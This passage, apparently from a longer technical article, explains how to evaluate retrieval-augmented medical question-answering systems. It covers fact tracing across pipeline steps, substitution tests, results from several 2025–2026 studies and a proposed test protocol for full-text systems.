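- **Retrieved but not cited:** statements 5 and 6. Removing the 11 irrelevant passages might help, or asking the model specifically about harms.
- **Cited but not stated:** statement 4. The model cited the passage but left out one of its two facts, so the writing prompt or the length limit is the place to look.

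The answer includes statement 7, but no retrieved evidence supports it, so the model presumably supplied it from memory. It makes the answer more complete, but a reader can't check it against the citations.

These labels show where a fact disappeared, but not always why. The model may have used passage 9 but left out the liver result as unimportant, or it may not have used the passage at all.

### What the Yale study found

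Kim and colleagues posted their study in November 2025 and later revised it. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without the top 16 passages from a search, which gave 800 responses.

Eighteen experts made 80,482 annotations. Nine medical students compared the passages and citations with the must-have statements, and nine residents and clinical fellows judged the responses without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. The students checked each of the 1,924 statements against 16 passages, so the retrieval step alone required 30,784 judgements.

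| Top 16 passages | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

The search did worse on exam-style questions, probably because they describe a patient's symptoms, while the evidence needed to answer them may be about a disease they don't mention. The definition of relevance is also strict, since a passage with useful background but no must-have fact counts as irrelevant.

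The models then used only part of what the search had found. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages, and only 41.3% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. The passages it cited covered 30.6% of the must-have statements, while all the retrieved passages together covered 40.7%. Llama cited 27.4% of the relevant passages. About a third of its references matched no retrieved passage. The researchers checked some of these by hand, and for 77.2% of the ones they checked, they could not verify that the reference existed.

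With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses that were entirely factual fell from 68% to 62%. The study is better evidence that this kind of retrieval didn't help than that it did harm. The drop is a net loss of 12 responses out of 200, which would be significant by McNemar's test only if responses with and without retrieval were rated differently on at most 37 questions. The share of statements that were factual fell by only 1.6 points, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual.

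The next table shows completeness by statement, grouped by what happened to the evidence when the model used retrieval.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

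The gains and losses in the first two rows may partly result from the grouping. A model tends to cite a passage when stating a fact from it, so facts the model included tend to fall in the first row and facts it omitted in the second. The last row doesn't have this problem, because the search finished before the model wrote anything. Llama's completeness fell by 7.3 points in that row, which suggests that retrieved passages can lead a weak model to omit facts it would otherwise have included.

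These figures also give a rough idea of where GPT-4o's omissions arose. The search found no evidence for about 59% of the must-have statements, the model left the evidence for another 10% uncited, and it cited evidence for 31%. Multiplying each share by the share of that group's content missing from the answers gives

- not retrieved: 0.59 × 0.436 ≈ 26 points
- retrieved but not cited: 0.10 × 0.412 ≈ 4 points
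- cited but not stated: 0.31 × 0.332 ≈ 10 points.

So about two-thirds of the missing content concerned facts that the search had missed, but a perfect search would not restore all of it. If GPT-4o covered the missed facts as well as it covered those whose evidence it cited, completeness on the missed facts would rise from 56.4% to 66.8%, which would add only about 6 points to overall completeness. Fixing the step that loses the most facts therefore does not always improve completeness the most.

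### A repair that helped weaker models

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both faults. To improve coverage, they had the model answer the question without documents and used that answer, including its reasoning, as the search query. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a small Llama model on the experts' relevance labels and used it to filter the top 256 results.

They tested the repaired pipeline on questions they had not used to design it. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with the same model without retrieval. The exam questions come from five public benchmarks, and the published cases are 1,278 clinical challenges from *JAMA* journals.

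| Model | Exam questions, original | Exam questions, repaired | Published cases, original | Published cases, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The repaired pipeline beat the original for all nine models tested on the exam questions. But the stronger the model, the less it gained over answering without retrieval, and the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, gained nothing.

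The researchers also had experts trace 27 of the published cases with Llama-3.1-8B. After the repair, precision in the top eight passages rose from 41.7% to 53.7% and coverage rose from 33.6% to 41.1%. Accuracy also improved, but 36.3% of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant, and the search found nothing relevant in six cases, up from five.

The new query method caused one of the failures. A child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, but the model's first reasoning favoured parvovirus B19. The query was built from that reasoning, so the search focused on parvovirus and never retrieved the evidence for ehrlichiosis. A wrong first guess can therefore keep the search from finding the evidence that would correct it. Searching with the original question as well might reduce this risk.

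Retrieval can help strong models, even though GPT-5.4 showed no gain. Exams and published cases mostly test established knowledge, which a strong model already has, so the passages add little and can mislead it. Retrieval helps much more with obscure findings. *EMBL AI Librarian* tested GPT-5.4 on 91 LitQA2 questions, rewritten so that the model had to supply the answer instead of choosing one. It was right 17.6% of the time without documents and 70.3% with web search.

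None of the Yale figures measures how well a model reads full articles. The models received passages retrieved from a mixed collection of PubMed records, textbooks, clinical guidelines, Wikipedia and the medical reference work StatPearls. A low coverage score could mean that the collection lacked a fact or that the search missed it. The study tested only pipelines that search once, so an agent that searches repeatedly might do better.

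### Substitution tests

Tracing facts by hand takes a lot of expert time. A substitution test is cheaper, because the tester replaces the output of one step, leaves everything else unchanged and looks only at the final score. To test retrieval, the tester runs the same questions with four kinds of context:

- **No context:** the model answers from memory.
- **Random context:** the model receives documents on unrelated subjects.
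- **Correct context:** the model receives documents known to contain the answer.
- **The system's own retrieval:** the model receives whatever the search finds.

If the model scores *N* with no text, *R* with irrelevant text, *C* with the correct evidence and *S* with the text its search finds, then *S* − *N* is how much the current search helps, and *C* − *S* is how much more a perfect search would add. The model gets 100% − *C* of the questions wrong even with the right evidence. If *R* is lower than *N*, irrelevant text does harm. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman ran tests of this kind by giving their pipeline no papers or the wrong gene's papers.

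The BioASQ challenge runs a similar comparison every year. Teams first answer the questions with evidence their own systems find, then answer again with documents and extracts chosen by experts. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) gives the best scores in each of four rounds, and the table shows their averages. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

| Question type | Own retrieval | Experts' evidence |
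|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A single name, such as a gene | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| A list of names | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Yes-or-no questions are poor at revealing retrieval faults, since a model can often answer them from memory or by luck. List questions are the best at it, because the system needs evidence for every item. Even with the experts' evidence, the best systems scored only about 0.5 on questions that asked for names or lists, so retrieval faults explain only some of the errors. These scores are preliminary, and experts may still add synonyms that would make some answers now marked wrong count as correct.

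The best scores in the two columns may also come from different systems. But *Retrieval Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (2026) describes one team's pipeline, whose answers also improved with the experts' evidence.

### The 2026 clinical question study

*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* includes all four contexts. GPT-4o wrote 8,530 questions from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, each with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". In the retrieval condition, the model received the top three abstracts from PubMed, excluding the source review.

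| Context | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| Random abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |
| Top three PubMed abstracts | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| Abstract of the source review | 91.6% | 93.2% |

The search raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 19.6 points, and a perfect search could have raised it by another 11.7. Even when the model was given the source abstract, 8.4% of its answers were wrong.

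The GPT-5 results need more caution, because the researchers extrapolated those with context from 500 questions that GPT-5 had already answered wrongly. The preprint of *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* gives the shares it then answered correctly: 23% with PubMed abstracts and 79% with the source abstract. The published scores match this calculation:

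67.8 + 32.2 × 0.23 = 75.2
67.8 + 32.2 × 0.79 = 93.2

The "23% accuracy gain" in the published paper's summary therefore appears to be the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrected. The estimated gain over all questions is 7.4 points.

The calculation assumes that context never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the PubMed abstracts made 11% of GPT-5's correct answers wrong, there would be no gain. Some of the corrections may also be due to chance, since random abstracts corrected 10% of the wrong answers. By the same formula, irrelevant text would raise GPT-5's score to 71.0%, and the content of the PubMed abstracts would add only about 4 points. The 65.1% in the table must come from a different calculation. A better test would run every context on a random sample of all the questions.

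A source leak explains the scores above 90% almost by definition, because GPT-4o wrote both the question and the answer from the same abstract that the tested models then received. They show that the models can find a stated conclusion in a short text, but not that they can reach that conclusion from the original trials. The researchers describe this condition as an approximate upper bound.

The researchers excluded the source review, so a direct leak can't explain the improvement to 75.2%, but an indirect leak might explain part of it. Cochrane updates its reviews, and each version can have its own PubMed record, so the search might return an earlier or later version with the same conclusion, or a guideline that quotes the review. A tester could measure this by removing every version of the review and every document that cites it, then running the questions again.

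The questions GPT-4o wrote probably make the scores higher than they would be in ordinary use. GPT-5 answered only 48.7% of 75 human-written questions correctly. People often asked whether any evidence existed, while GPT-4o's questions tended to assume that it did.

### Following a fact through a full article

A pipeline that reads full articles can lose a fact at more steps between the search and the answer. For LitQA2, Skarlinski and colleagues counted how often the paper containing the answer was still present after each of four steps: the search, the ranking of passages, the selection of summaries and the final citation. *AstaBench* (2025) lists a full-text system from 2024 that found the right paper for 69.9% of 199 questions but ranked it in the top 30 results for only 62.8%. Ranking therefore lost about one in ten of the right papers that the search had found.

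Tracing an error requires tracking the needed fact as well as the paper it came from, because an answer can cite the right article even after a summary has dropped the fact. *A Systems-Level Analysis* counts a retrieval failure only when no retrieved passage comes from the right document. With a long article, that rule would count retrieval as successful if it returned a passage from the introduction, even if the answer is in a table.

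A tester should therefore record the exact sentence or table cell that contains each must-have fact, then look for the fact in the output of every step. The table shows results for 400 facts in a hypothetical pipeline that summarises articles in segments. The facts appear only in the body of an article, so the pipeline can't get them from the abstract.

| Step | What the tester checks | Facts left | Kept at this step |
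|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The results include the article | 320 | 80% |
| Access | The system opens the full text | 240 | 75% |
| Parsing | The sentence or table cell is intact in the extracted text | 228 | 95% |
| Segment summary | The summary of that segment states the fact | 182 | 80% |
| Merge | The merged summary still states it | 155 | 85% |
| Answer | The answer states it and cites the article | 140 | 90% |

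Only 35% of the facts reach the answer. Search and access account for 160 of the 260 missing facts, though a tester who looked only at the missing facts might have thought the summaries were the main problem. With tree merging or refining, the tester should repeat the merge check after every round. If the system selects passages instead of summarising, a single check of whether a selected passage contains the fact replaces the summary and merge rows.

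A step can also distort a fact, for example by changing a dose, so the tester needs to label the fact as intact, distorted or missing at each step. Some facts depend on several parts of an article, as the 15% rate of raised liver enzymes does in the gout trial. The tester should record the location of every part, because the fact is intact only if all of them reach the merge.

The tester can use substitution here too, replacing the automatically extracted text of a table with a hand-corrected copy, or the merged summary with the whole article. If the answers don't improve, losses at that step matter little for these questions.

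Errors are harder to trace in agents because agents don't follow a fixed sequence of steps. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) describes a model that reads the record of a run along with the correct answer and labels the first step that went wrong. It chooses among four faults: a badly formatted answer, faulty reasoning, a failed search, and faulty reasoning that kept the agent from searching for what it needed. The ehrlichiosis case resembles the last fault.

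### A test protocol for full-text systems

The number of questions depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. If *g* is that gain and *d* is the share of questions on which two versions differ in correctness, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% threshold is about

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g².

If the versions differ on 24% of questions, as in the earlier example, detecting a gain of 10 points takes about 190 questions, a gain of 6 points about 520, and a gain of 3 points about 2,100.

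Tracing needs fewer questions because each supplies several facts, but those facts are not independent. If the search misses an article, all the facts in it are lost. With *m* facts per question and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the effective sample size is the total number of facts divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Two hundred questions with ten facts each and a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 540 independent facts, enough to estimate a 40% loss to within about 4 percentage points.

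A complete test could then run as follows:

1. Collect about 520 questions in clinicians' own words from systematic reviews published after the model's training data ends. Choose reviews whose included studies are available in full, and hide the reviews from the search. Label whether the abstracts contain each answer, and add some questions whose only relevant study is missing from the collection.
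2. Have two clinicians write the must-have statements for each question and record where in the articles each fact appears. A model can draft the statements, but people should check them. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the essential facts for exam-style questions, it agreed with a medical student on 80.9% of the statements checked.
3. Run the same model and prompt with no documents, random articles, the correct abstracts, the correct full articles and the system's own retrieval. The third and fourth of these runs provide the abstract-only comparison.
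4. Save the output of every step, including the queries, the extracted text and each summary, along with the date and the version of every component.
5. Trace the must-have facts on a random 200 of the questions. Include questions that the system answered correctly, since a right answer can hide a failed search.
6. Identify the step where a substitution raises the score most, repair it, and test the repair on questions that nobody used to design it.

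A tester could take questions about supplementary files from *LABBench2* (2026). It also includes LitQA3, which succeeds LitQA2 and has questions that require full text. But both sets test knowledge of biology research, so they can't replace clinical questions.

Automatic checkers can extend the tracing to more questions, but only after their verdicts have been compared with clinicians' verdicts on the same answers. In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge whether retrieved text supports each claim in an answer. Their system can check the answers to 100 questions in about two and a half minutes, but its F1 against GPT-4.1's labels was only 0.53 for supported claims and 0.41 for contradicted ones. Such a checker can help choose which answers experts should read first, but it is too unreliable to measure a small improvement.

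Kim and colleagues advise repeating the comparison against a no-retrieval baseline whenever the model, the search method, the collection or the intended use changes. Their results show why, since the repair that raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 5 points on published cases left GPT-5.4 performing slightly worse than with no documents. For a full-text system, the comparison should also be rerun when the parser, segment length or summary prompt changes.

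A rerun doesn't always need all 520 questions. After changing the parser, the tester can first check whether the recorded sentences and table cells are still intact, which takes no clinical judgement. A new model needs the full test because it affects every step that uses it. If the new model's score without documents is much higher than the old one's, some of the questions may have been in its training data, and the tester should replace them with questions from newer reviews.
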